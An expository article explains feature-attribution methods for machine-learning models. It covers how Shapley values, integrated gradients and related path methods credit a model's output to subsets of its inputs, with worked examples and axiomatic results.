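# Set-Function Attribution: Crediting a Model's Output to Subsets of Its Inputs

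## Features, set functions and integrated gradients

Feature attribution methods explain a trained machine-learning model's prediction on a single input by assigning a number to each feature. A feature is any input element that can receive credit, such as a pixel, a piece of a word, or a column of a table. The number is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. Set-function attribution starts from a richer description of the same prediction, which gives the model's output on every subset of the features. A list with one number per feature is one way to summarize that description.

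Suppose a network that sorts photographs into categories receives a photograph of a sea snake, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel. Its input is 150,528 numbers, and its output is a probability for each category, including 0.90 for "sea snake". An attribution of that 0.90 is a list of 150,528 scores, one for each input number, which people usually view as a heat map on top of the photograph. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the goal as finding the pixels responsible for the label.

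The features' scores are measured against a baseline, a reference input whose values stand in for features that count as absent. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the baseline by noting that people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For photographs, they suggest an all-black image, on which the network's output is close to zero. If the network's output for "sea snake" is 0.01 on the black image, the features' scores add up to the remaining 0.89. In a two-feature example with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the model's output without feature 2 is its output on (1, 0).

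### Subsets and their values

The ground set is the finite set of elements whose subsets we consider, here the two features {1, 2}. It has four subsets: ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. A set function $G$ assigns a number to each subset, so here it consists of four numbers. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a simple way to choose them. Features in the subset keep their input values, the others take their baseline values, and the model runs on the resulting mixture. $G(\{1\})$ is then the output on (1, 0). Other constructions exist, and the choice among them matters a good deal. The number of subsets doubles with each new element, so twenty features have more than a million subsets, and listing every value of $G$ for a photograph is infeasible.

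The marginal gain of an element is the change in $G$ when it joins a subset, $G(S \cup \{i\}) - G(S)$. Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with breakfast drinks, where $G$ is the price a typical person would pay. If coffee alone is worth 5, tea alone 4, and the two together 7, the marginal gain of tea is 4 when added to nothing but only 2 when added to coffee, because either drink will wake a person up.

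A set function is submodular when an element's marginal gain never grows as the subset grows, and coffee and tea fit that pattern of diminishing returns. A set function is supermodular when marginal gains never shrink, as with coffee and milk. If coffee alone is worth 5, milk alone 1 and the two together 8, milk adds 1 by itself and 3 when coffee is already present. Bilmes then adds lemon and gives one set function over all four items that contains substitutes, complements and pairs that do not affect each other, so it is neither submodular nor supermodular.

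In an image classifier, the contribution of a patch probably depends on which other patches are visible. For the class "sea snake", two patches of the same scales may be redundant, while a head and a body may count for little until both are visible. *Submodularity in Action* (2020) calls a set function monotone if adding elements to a subset never lowers its value. A classifier may not meet this condition, since a patch that looks like a garden hose could easily lower the probability of "sea snake".

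### Three questions about the same numbers

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods each consist of choosing a set function and then summarizing it, since no user can read $2^n$ numbers. Different summaries can answer different questions.

One question is how to divide the total, $G$ of the full set minus $G$ of the empty set, among the individual elements, so that each gets a score.

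Another question is which subset of a given size $k$ has the highest value. The answer is a set without scores, and finding it by brute force means trying every candidate, of which there are about 17 trillion when choosing 10 elements out of 100. Covert and colleagues list some related problems, such as finding the smallest subset whose value reaches a threshold. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction between scoring every feature and finding a subset that suffices to preserve or change the output.

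Sometimes the user already has a group of features in mind and wants to know how much the group contributes to the model's output. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give the example of a lender whose model has one column for payments less than three months late and another for payments more than three months late. The lender may want a single score for late payment. It can add the two individual scores or treat the pair as a single element, and the results can differ.

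Different ways of assigning credit can give very different answers, even when people agree completely about what the model does. Suppose that either of two features is enough for the full output, so that $G$ is 0 for the empty set and 1 for {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. An even split gives each feature 1/2, while treating the pair as a group gives it 1. The best subset of size one is either {1} or {2}, and adding the other feature would not change the output.

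Much of the disagreement between attribution methods is of this kind. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order of importance, 0 no relation). Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a set function, a baseline and the other settings, and that many published comparisons do not meet this condition. They deal mainly with methods that divide a total among the features. Comparing such a method with one that selects a subset adds another source of mismatch.

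### Two ways to share the total

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Put the elements in a random order, add them one at a time, and note the marginal gain of each as it arrives. An element's Shapley value is its average marginal gain over all orders. As a formula, with $N$ for the ground set, $n$ for its size and $|S|$ for the number of elements in $S$:

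$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[G(S \cup \{i\}) - G(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the elements of $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[G(\{1\}) - G(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[G(\{1,2\}) - G(\{2\})\bigr].$$

Now take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The product is 0 if either factor is 0, so $G$ is 1 for {1, 2} and 0 for the empty set, {1} and {2}. Adding feature 1 first leaves $G$ at 0, and adding it second raises $G$ from 0 to 1, so its average contribution is 1/2. The same holds for feature 2. Both features also scored 1/2 in the earlier case where either feature was enough, so a user cannot tell from these scores whether the model needs both features or just one.

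Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, works with the slope of the model instead of its values on subsets. The gradient with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature moves a little. Looking at the gradient only at the input can mislead. Their example is a network with one feature, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At the input $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and the feature would get no credit for an output that it raised by 1. IG therefore collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

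$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the line travelled. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature its full credit of 1.

For $x_1 x_2$ the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. At fraction $\alpha$ of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), $x_2$ equals $\alpha$, so

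$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and IG gives (1/2, 1/2) as well. The baseline carries a lot of weight in this result. Sarpong and Commey repeat the calculation with the baseline (1, 0), from which only feature 2 has to change, and the scores become (0, 1). The model and the prediction are the same as before; only the comparison has changed.

The two methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Sundararajan and colleagues put IG at 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a Shapley estimate needs many random orders, each of which takes 10,000 runs of the model.

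### Four properties, and where the two methods part

Both methods have four properties that their advocates treat as requirements, or axioms. Completeness means the scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Linearity means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Dummy means a feature the model does not depend on gets a score of zero. Symmetry means two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the model's output and their values match each other in both the input and the baseline.

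Completeness and symmetry alone force the answer (1/2, 1/2) for $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), so the match between the two methods there is weak evidence that they agree in general. It does extend some way. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, proved that the scores coincide for any plain product of features, whatever the input and the baseline, and for sums of such products. They also coincide when the model is a sum of differentiable functions of one feature each. Outside these cases they can separate, as three small models with the baseline (0, 0) show:

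| Model | Input | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $x_1 x_2^2$ | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 3) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) |

All three models have the same set function, with 0 for the three smaller subsets and 1 for the pair. The Shapley value depends only on those four numbers, so it is the same for all three models. IG depends on how the model's output changes along the line from the baseline to the input. In the last row, $x_1$ is the smaller value all along this line, so IG gives it all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

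It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Feng and colleagues fitted neural networks to 10,000 simulated data points from each of two formulas, compared the methods at 100 inputs, and judged the differences not excessively big. Their formulas had five and eight features, far fewer than a photograph has.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with all four properties for every set function. Sundararajan and colleagues made a related claim for IG among methods that integrate gradients along a path, but later authors have disputed the uniqueness claims for IG. But Shapley's theorem applies only after somebody has chosen $G$, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out, and researchers have turned models into set functions in several ways that give very different scores.

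### The set-function framing of 2023

Set functions were thus part of attribution long before *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, Google Research, 2023) first used them to recast IG. For an image classifier, the paper defines $G(S)$ as the probability of the predicted class when the model is given only the features in $S$, and looks for the subset of at most $k$ features with the highest value. To use gradients, it describes a subset by a mask, a vector with one entry per element, where 0 means absent and 1 means present, and then allows entries in between. A continuous extension of $G$ is a function on such masks that equals $G$ whenever every entry is 0 or 1. For the product example, it is $g(s_1, s_2) = s_1 s_2$. IG is then the integral of the gradient of $g$ as all entries of the mask rise together from 0 to 1. The Greedy PIG algorithm repeats that calculation in rounds,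 fixing the top-scoring features each time.

When features are redundant, Axiotis et al. want to pinpoint a small number of them, and they note that their formulation does not cover applications in which every redundant feature should get an equal score. They present their work as a generalisation "to set functions" of the IG paper by Sundararajan et al. and of five later papers: Qi et al. (2019), Goh et al. (2021), Kapishnikov et al. (2021), Sattarzadeh et al. (2021) and Lundstrom et al. (2022).

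## Turning a model and an input into a set function

A trained model usually has no built-in way to run on part of an input. To turn a model and an input into a set function, the user has to choose what the elements are, what replaces an absent element, and which number to take from the output. Methods that use gradients also require choosing what a mask entry between 0 and 1 means. Each of these choices can change the scores substantially, even for the same model and input.

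### The ground set

For the photograph of the sea snake, the ground set could be the 150,528 colour values, the 50,176 pixels, or 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Axiotis and colleagues use the colour values. If the elements are patches, the 768 colour values in each patch are included or excluded together. If the input is a graph, the elements can be its edges.

Grouping features in this way does not change the underlying set function but uses fewer of its values. Chen and colleagues define the value of a set of groups as the value of the union of their features. If there are three features and the first two form a group, four of the original eight subsets remain: the empty set, the first two features, the third feature alone, and all three features.

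Replacing several inputs with a summary of them is riskier. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) give the example of an advertiser who pays for clicks on search ads and on ads on other websites. From one period to the next, the price of a search click rises from \$1 to \$2, while the number of search clicks stays at 100. The price of a click on the other ads rises from 1 cent to 2 cents, and the number of those clicks grows from 100 to 10,000. Total spending rises from \$101 to \$400, and the advertiser wants to know how much of the \$299 increase is due to prices.

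If the elements are the two prices and the two click counts, with the earlier period as the baseline, the Shapley values of the prices are +\$100 and +\$50.50. If the elements are the average price per click and the total number of clicks, the Shapley value of the average price is about −\$2,397, because the average fell from 50.5 cents to about 4 cents as cheap clicks came to make up most of the total. Both sets of scores add up to \$299. Sun and Sundararajan prefer to use separate prices, which seems right because both prices doubled.

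### Removing elements

The simplest removal rule, already described, gives every absent element its baseline value. Even a baseline of zero is ambiguous, because its meaning depends on how the inputs are scaled. Axiotis et al. use zeros with MobileNetV2, an image classifier that rescales pixel values before processing them, so their zero image is grey, not black.

Any fixed fill colour also gives zero credit to pixels that already have that colour. Suppose the sea snake has black and white bands. With black fill, removing a black pixel leaves the image unchanged, so its marginal gain, Shapley value and IG score are all 0, however much the network relies on the bands. White fill does the same to the white bands. Axiotis and colleagues mention that Kapishnikov and colleagues (2019) averaged IG over a black and a white baseline. Since IG and the Shapley value are both linear, averaging the two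 sets of scores is the same as averaging the two set functions. A black pixel then gets half the score it would have with the white baseline, instead of 0.

Some image methods blur the absent pixels, which avoids hard edges. But a blurred pixel is a weighted average of the original pixels around it, so it still contains information that is supposed to be missing. Blurring therefore violates Covert and colleagues' requirement that $G(S)$ not depend on the values of elements outside $S$. They note that it fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. If a network can still recognise the mountain in a fully blurred photograph, $G(\varnothing)$ is already high, which leaves little of the output to divide among the pixels.

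Another approach is to fill the gap with values from other examples and average the model's output over many such fillings. There are two main versions:

- **Independent draws** take the missing values from the dataset without regard to the features that stay. This is the default in SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values.
- **Conditional draws** take only values that could occur together with the features that stay. For a photograph, this requires a generative model that can paint a plausible rest of the image around the visible pixels.

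### Inputs unlike the training data

A fixed fill or an independent draw can easily produce an input that resembles nothing in the training data. If a loan applicant is 60 years old with 35 years of work experience, and we keep the experience but take the age from another applicant, the model may receive a 22-year-old with 35 years of experience. Similarly, a network trained on ordinary photographs has probably never classified a snake's head on a flat grey field.

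Training pushes a network towards correct outputs on examples like those in its training set, but it does not directly constrain the output for a half-grey image. The network may respond to the edges and corners of the grey area. $G(S)$ then combines the effect of losing the information outside $S$ with the effect of showing the network an unusual image, and we cannot separate the two from the value of $G(S)$ alone.

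The effect on $G$ can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that two features are always equal in the training data, both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. Model A computes $x_1$, and model B computes $3x_1 - 2x_1x_2$. Both output 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1), so no training example tells them apart. On (1, 0), which never occurs, A outputs 1 and B outputs 3. At the input (1, 1), their Shapley values are as follows:

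| Replacement for absent features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Independent draw | (1/2, 0) | (1, −1/2) |
| Conditional draw | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

With zero fill, feature 2 of model B gets −1 entirely because of the output of 3 on an impossible input. Changing the 3 to 300 would make the score far more negative without affecting any prediction on realistic data. Conditional draws remove this problem, since they never produce (1, 0). But they also give feature 2 of model A a score of 1/4, although A ignores that feature, because knowing feature 2 is as good as knowing feature 1. (The totals in the table differ because $G(\varnothing)$ is 0 with zero fill and 1/2 with random draws.)

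The better behaviour depends on what the user wants to know. Someone checking which inputs a lending model uses would not want credit to go to a column the model ignores, but someone asking which information in a realistic application supports the prediction may well accept such credit. Covert and colleagues argue for conditional draws because, they say, no other rule is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, though they concede that these draws are hard to compute.

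Another option is to change the model so that it handles missing values routinely. INVASE, a feature-selection method that Covert and colleagues describe, replaces some features with zeros during training, so that its model learns to treat a zero as a missing value. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) single out models that already accept "not available" as a value, which is common in lending. These models have a natural set function, which marks every absent feature as "not available". They argue that Shapley values are not well defined for other models, because the values depend on how the model is extended to subsets, whereas IG needs only two inputs. Merrill and colleagues worked for a company that was promoting its own extension of IG. The advantage they describe is limited, because one of the two inputs is the baseline, so users must still choose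 between black, grey and white.

The removal rule matters again when researchers test attributions, since many tests delete features and watch the output.

### The output to measure

A classifier returns a probability for every class, and $G$ needs a single number. Axiotis and colleagues propose two objectives. Write $x_S$ for the input after removal of everything outside $S$, and $c^*$ for the predicted class on the full input $x$. The softmax objective, named after the function that turns a network's raw class scores into probabilities, is the $G$ already described for Greedy PIG:

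$$G_{\text{softmax}}(S) = f_{c^*}(x_S)$$

The log-likelihood objective compares the probabilities of all classes with those on the full input:

$$G_{\text{log}}(S) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,\log f_j(x_S)$$

Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) on the full input and (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) on some subset. The softmax objective is 0.40 for the full input and 0.90 for the subset, so it prefers the subset to the whole input. The log-likelihood for the full input is

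$$0.40 \log 0.40 + 0.35 \log 0.35 + 0.25 \log 0.25 \approx -1.08,$$

and for the subset it is

$$0.40 \log 0.90 + 0.35 \log 0.05 + 0.25 \log 0.05 \approx -1.84.$$

The subset does much worse by this measure because the network's output on it doesn't reflect how unsure the network was on the full input. The difference of 0.76 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so no subset can beat the full input under the log-likelihood objective. Axiotis et al. point out that a subset can easily beat the full input under the softmax objective when the network is uncertain.

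Neither objective seems to me better in general. A user who wants the strongest evidence for the top class may be satisfied with the subset that yields 0.90, but that subset would poorly explain why the network was uncertain among three classes. The log-likelihood objective is older than Greedy PIG. Covert and colleagues list two earlier methods, L2X and REAL-X, that measure the loss between the output on a subset and the output on the full input.

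If the correct label is available, $G$ can measure accuracy instead, for example as the log probability of the correct class. If the second class was correct in the example above, $G$ is $\log 0.35 \approx -1.05$ for the full input and $\log 0.05 \approx -3.00$ for the subset. The network is more confident on the subset than on the full input, but it gives the correct class a lower probability.

Even for a single class, the output can be measured on different scales. Many methods use the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the probability $p$. Suppose each of two features adds 2 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is present. Then the features do not interact on the log-odds scale. If the log-odds start at 0, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with one feature and to 0.98 with both, so the features look redundant. If the log-odds start at −4, the probability goes from 0.02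 to 0.12 and then to 0.50, so the features look like complements. Whether $G$ is submodular can therefore depend on the output scale as well as on the model.

### Objectives for feature selection and counterfactuals

Axiotis and colleagues use the same framework for two further tasks. One is feature selection, where the goal is to choose table columns for a whole dataset rather than to explain one prediction. Here $G(S)$ is the highest log-likelihood the model can reach on the dataset when trained on only the columns in $S$. Computing each value of $G$ requires a training run, so they also propose a faster version that keeps the parameters of a model trained on all columns and only removes columns from its input. This version has a gradient with respect to the mask, but the model again receives unfamiliar inputs, a problem that retraining avoids.

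Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for the output to be different. For them, $G(S)$ is the largest change in the output that one can achieve by altering only the features in $S$. Take the product $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), and let each feature vary between 0 and 1. Setting either feature to 0 changes the output by 1, and changing both achieves no more, so $G$ is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the other three subsets. Under the earlier definition, where $S$ held the features that stay and $G(S)$ was the resulting output, $G$ was 1 only for the pair. The output of 1 requires both features, so changing either one to 0 is enough to remove it. Some methods for image regions combine the two definitions and score a subset both for preserving the output when it is kept and for lowering the output when it is removed.

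### Two continuous extensions

Greedy PIG and IG extend $G$ to masks with entries between 0 and 1 by mask scaling:

$$g(s) = f\bigl(x_0 + s \odot (x - x_0)\bigr)$$

Here $x_0$ is the baseline, $s$ is the mask, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A mask entry of 0.5 puts a pixel halfway between its baseline value and its value in the photograph. With a grey baseline, a mask of all 0.5s gives a washed-out version of the whole image.

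Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, defined a different extension, which is linear in each mask entry and equals $G$ whenever all the entries are 0 or 1. Its formula is

$$\hat g(s) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} G(S) \prod_{i \in S} s_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - s_i).$$

Each mask entry $s_i$ is now the probability of including element $i$, independently of the others, and $\hat g(s)$ is the expected value of $G$ on the resulting random subset. For a mask full of 0.5s, $\hat g$ averages $G$ over images in which each pixel is either fully present or fully absent.

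For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), mask scaling gives $g(s) = s_1^2 s_2$. The set function is 1 for the subset containing both inputs and 0 for the other subsets, so the multilinear extension is $\hat g(s) = s_1 s_2$. The two functions agree on all four subsets, but at $s = (0.5, 0.5)$ mask scaling gives 1/8 and the multilinear extension gives 1/4.

Now let both mask entries rise together from 0 to 1, and integrate the gradient along the way. At $s = (t, t)$, the derivatives of $s_1^2 s_2$ are $2t^2$ and $t^2$, while both derivatives of $s_1 s_2$ are $t$:

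| Extension | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask scaling | $\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = 2/3$ | $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = 1/3$ |
| Multilinear | $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$ | $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$ |

Mask scaling gives the IG scores, because differentiating $g$ with respect to $s_i$ produces the factor $x_i - x_{0,i}$ in the IG formula. Economists who study cost sharing had long used this calculation, which they called the Aumann–Shapley method. Owen proved that the multilinear extension gives the Shapley values for every set function.

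The reason is easiest to see with arrival times. Let each element arrive at a random moment between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If element $i$ arrives at moment $t$, each other element is already there with probability $t$, so the expected marginal gain of $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \hat g}{\partial s_i}(t, \ldots, t) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}\bigl[G(S \cup \{i\}) - G(S)\bigr].$$

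Averaging over $t$ turns the factor $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}$ into $\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$, which is exactly the weight in the Shapley formula.

Completeness requires averaging over all $t$. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) note in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that using only $t = 1/2$ gives the Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory. For a product of three features at (1, 1, 1), with zeros as the baseline, each feature's Banzhaf value is 1/4, so the values sum to 3/4 instead of 1.

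### When the two extensions give the same scores

The Shapley value and IG agree for sums of plain products of features and for sums of functions of one feature each. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree for every baseline and input only if the model is a sum of these two parts. The model $x_1^2 x_2$ does not have this form because it multiplies the square of one feature by another feature, and neural networks hardly ever have it. The methods can still agree at a particular input, as they do for $x_1^2 x_2^2$ at (1, 1), where both split the credit equally because of symmetry.

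Their proof for two features also explains the 2/3. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$ measures how strongly the features interact at a point, and for $x_1^2 x_2$ it equals $2x_1$. The diagonal from the baseline to the input divides the square between them into two halves. IG gives feature 1 all of the interaction in the half where $x_1 > x_2$, which integrates to 2/3, and gives feature 2 the remaining 1/3 from the other half. The Shapley value splits the total of 1 evenly between the features, regardless of where in the square the interaction occurs.

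This makes the multilinear extension the natural choice for sharing out only $G$. It works with any removal rule, whereas mask scaling also depends on the model's behaviour on faded inputs. That may be useful when a feature such as income can take intermediate values, but for pixels it is harder to justify letting the model's response to a faded snake affect the credit.

*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) mixes the two constructions by combining Shapley's weights on subsets with an IG-style path. It shows that, for a multilinear model, the resulting scores recover only $1/d$ of the value of an interaction among $d$ features. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the scores would add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

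### What the extensions cost

The main argument for mask scaling is speed. One gradient calculation gives the derivatives for all mask entries at once and takes only a few times as much computation as running the model. Even the 2,000 steps per image that Axiotis and colleagues use for IG are practical. But the method needs a useful gradient, and Merrill and colleagues point out that models built from decision trees don't have one, because their output is piecewise constant.

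The multilinear extension has no such requirement, but computing it exactly takes all $2^n$ values of $G$. The derivative of $\hat g$ is a difference between two values of $G$, so the network's gradient, which is a slope of $f$, can't replace it. For $f = x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1), the slope with respect to $x_1$ is 2, but adding feature 1 when feature 2 is already present raises $G$ by 1.

Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, therefore estimate the integral by sampling. They step through a grid of values of $t$, draw random subsets at each value, and calculate every element's marginal gain. Each subset requires one run of the model, plus one run per element with that element added or removed, so the choice of ground set largely determines whether the multilinear extension is practical. With 101 grid values and two subsets at each, the sea-snake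 photograph would need about 30 million runs if the elements are colour values, and about 40,000 if they are the 196 patches.

Okhrati and Lipani also tried pairing each random subset with its complement, which reduced the random error further. In their tests on two datasets, their estimates varied less than those from sampling random orders, and were more accurate on the dataset small enough to compute exact Shapley values. Liu and colleagues report that later work found the grid version biased. *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes a version that draws $t$ at random for each subset, which removes the error from the grid.

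## What path integrals guarantee and what they miss about subsets

IG collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, but the same calculation works along any other route. Take a continuous curve $\gamma(t)$ that starts at the baseline $x'$ when $t = 0$ and reaches the input $x$ when $t = 1$. The path method for this curve gives feature $i$ the score

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

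The integrand is the model's slope with respect to feature $i$ times that feature's speed along the path, so a feature receives credit only while it changes. On the straight-line path, the speed is constant at $x_i - x'_i$, and the formula becomes IG.

Completeness takes one line to prove. By the chain rule, the integrands add up to the rate at which the output changes along the path, so

$$\sum_i A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t))\,dt = f(x) - f(x').$$

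Completeness holds for every path along which the model has a gradient almost everywhere, so it gives no reason to prefer one such path over another. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that replacing the straight line with another path keeps completeness but may lose symmetry.

### Paths along the edges of the mask cube

Masks with $n$ entries between 0 and 1 fill an $n$-dimensional cube, and the corners of the cube are the subsets. Take the mask-scaling extension $g(s_1, s_2) = s_1^2 s_2$ from the previous section, for which the cube is a square. One path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) first raises $s_1$ from 0 to 1 and then raises $s_2$. On the first edge $s_2$ stands still, so feature 1 gets all the credit:

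$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial s_1}(t, 0)\,dt = g(1, 0) - g(0, 0) = G(\{1\}) - G(\varnothing).$$

Feature 2 gets $G(\{1,2\}) - G(\{1\})$ on the second edge. Both scores are marginal gains, and neither depends on the values of $g$ partway along an edge.

With more features, a path along the edges still adds them one at a time, and each feature's score is its marginal gain when it is added. There are $n!$ such paths, one for each order, and the average of their scores is the Shapley value. In the example, the two edge paths give (0, 1) and (1, 0), which average to (1/2, 1/2), while the diagonal gives the IG scores (2/3, 1/3).

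Sun and Sundararajan describe a procedure that connects the Shapley value to IG. It splits each feature's rise from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal steps, shuffles the steps of all features together, and averages each feature's contribution over the shuffles. With $m = 1$, each feature is added all at once, and the average is the Shapley value. As $m$ grows, most of the random paths stay close to the diagonal, where all features rise together, and for well-behaved functions the average approaches IG. For $s_1^2 s_2$, feature 1's average score is $(4m-1)/(6m)$, which is 1/2 for one step, 7/12 for two, 0.65 for ten, and 2/3 in the limit.

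IG can give nonzero credit even when every subset has the same value. Consider the model $x_1(1 - x_1)x_2$ at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). Its output is 0 on all four subsets, so every marginal gain and Shapley value is 0. But its output is positive along the diagonal between these points, and IG gives $-1/6$ to feature 1 and $+1/6$ to feature 2. The scores add up to 0, as completeness requires.

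The multilinear extension rules this out. Sun and Sundararajan proved that if a path never moves a feature backwards, its scores on a multilinear function are a weighted average of the scores from the edge paths, and the weights do not depend on the function. So each score is an average of marginal gains, whichever such path the user picks.

### A theorem borrowed from cost sharing

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods with completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance means that the scores depend only on the function a model computes, not on how its code computes it. They didn't prove the claim, but cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing costs.

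In Friedman's setting, several customers place demands with a supplier, $f(x)$ is the cost of meeting all the demands, and each customer pays a nonnegative share. The cost is zero when nobody demands anything, varies smoothly, and never falls when a demand rises. Friedman proved that under these conditions any rule that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy is a weighted average of path methods with monotone paths, along which no demand decreases.

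Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. A network's output can fall as a feature grows, so attributions have to include negative scores. Once negative scores are allowed, the four properties do not exclude a path that doubles back.

Their counterexample uses $f = x_1 x_2$ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path goes around three sides of the square:

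1. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), only $x_2$ moves. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 0$, so nobody gets credit.
2. From (0, 1) to (1, 1), $x_1$ rises while $x_2 = 1$, and feature 1 gets $+1$.
3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0), $x_2$ falls back while $x_1 = 1$, and feature 2 gets $-1$.

The scores are $(1, -1)$, even though feature 2 has the same value in the input as in the baseline. This method has all four properties, but it isn't an average of monotone paths. The product never decreases when a feature grows, so every monotone path gives nonnegative scores here, and so does any average of them.

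An example from the paper's appendix shows how little the four properties restrict the scores. It keeps the product and the baseline, uses the input (1, 1), and takes a path that runs clockwise around the whole square $n$ times before going up the diagonal. Each lap adds 1 to feature 1's score and subtracts 1 from feature 2's, so the scores are $(0.5 + n,\ 0.5 - n)$. Ten laps give $(10.5, -9.5)$, which still add up to 1.

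Paths that double back occur in practice, although nobody would propose this one for pixels. Researchers also use IG to score neurons inside a network. As the input moves along the straight line, a hidden neuron's activation can rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that the neuron's score then comes from a path method with a non-monotone path. They left open whether every method with the four properties is an average over paths of some kind.

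To repair the original claim, they added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. For models with a continuous gradient, they proved that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom if and only if it is a weighted average of monotone path methods.

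The main step of the proof is to add a linear function to such a model. The model's slopes are bounded, so if the linear function is steep enough, the sum never decreases and Friedman's theorem applies to it. Completeness and dummy fix the scores of the linear part, and by linearity one can subtract them to get the model's own scores. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with kinks, such as those built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise), provided that the paths spend almost no time on the kinks.

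It seems reasonable to require non-negative scores when the output can only rise, and this requirement excludes the laps. The repaired theorem still covers a large family of methods, including both IG and the Shapley value.

### Reasons for the straight line

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a fixed smooth path that does not cross itself, only the path-integral formula satisfies a short list of axioms, so the only remaining choice is the path. Symmetry does not settle that choice. The straight line is symmetric because it treats all features alike, but Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that other single paths are symmetric too. Symmetry applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, so a path can follow the straight line in those cases and deviate from it in all others.

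Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that scores stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Every feature can then be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without changing the scores. Because the features now have matching values, symmetry applies to every pair, and the entries of the path have to rise together. IG is therefore the only method that uses a single monotone path and satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

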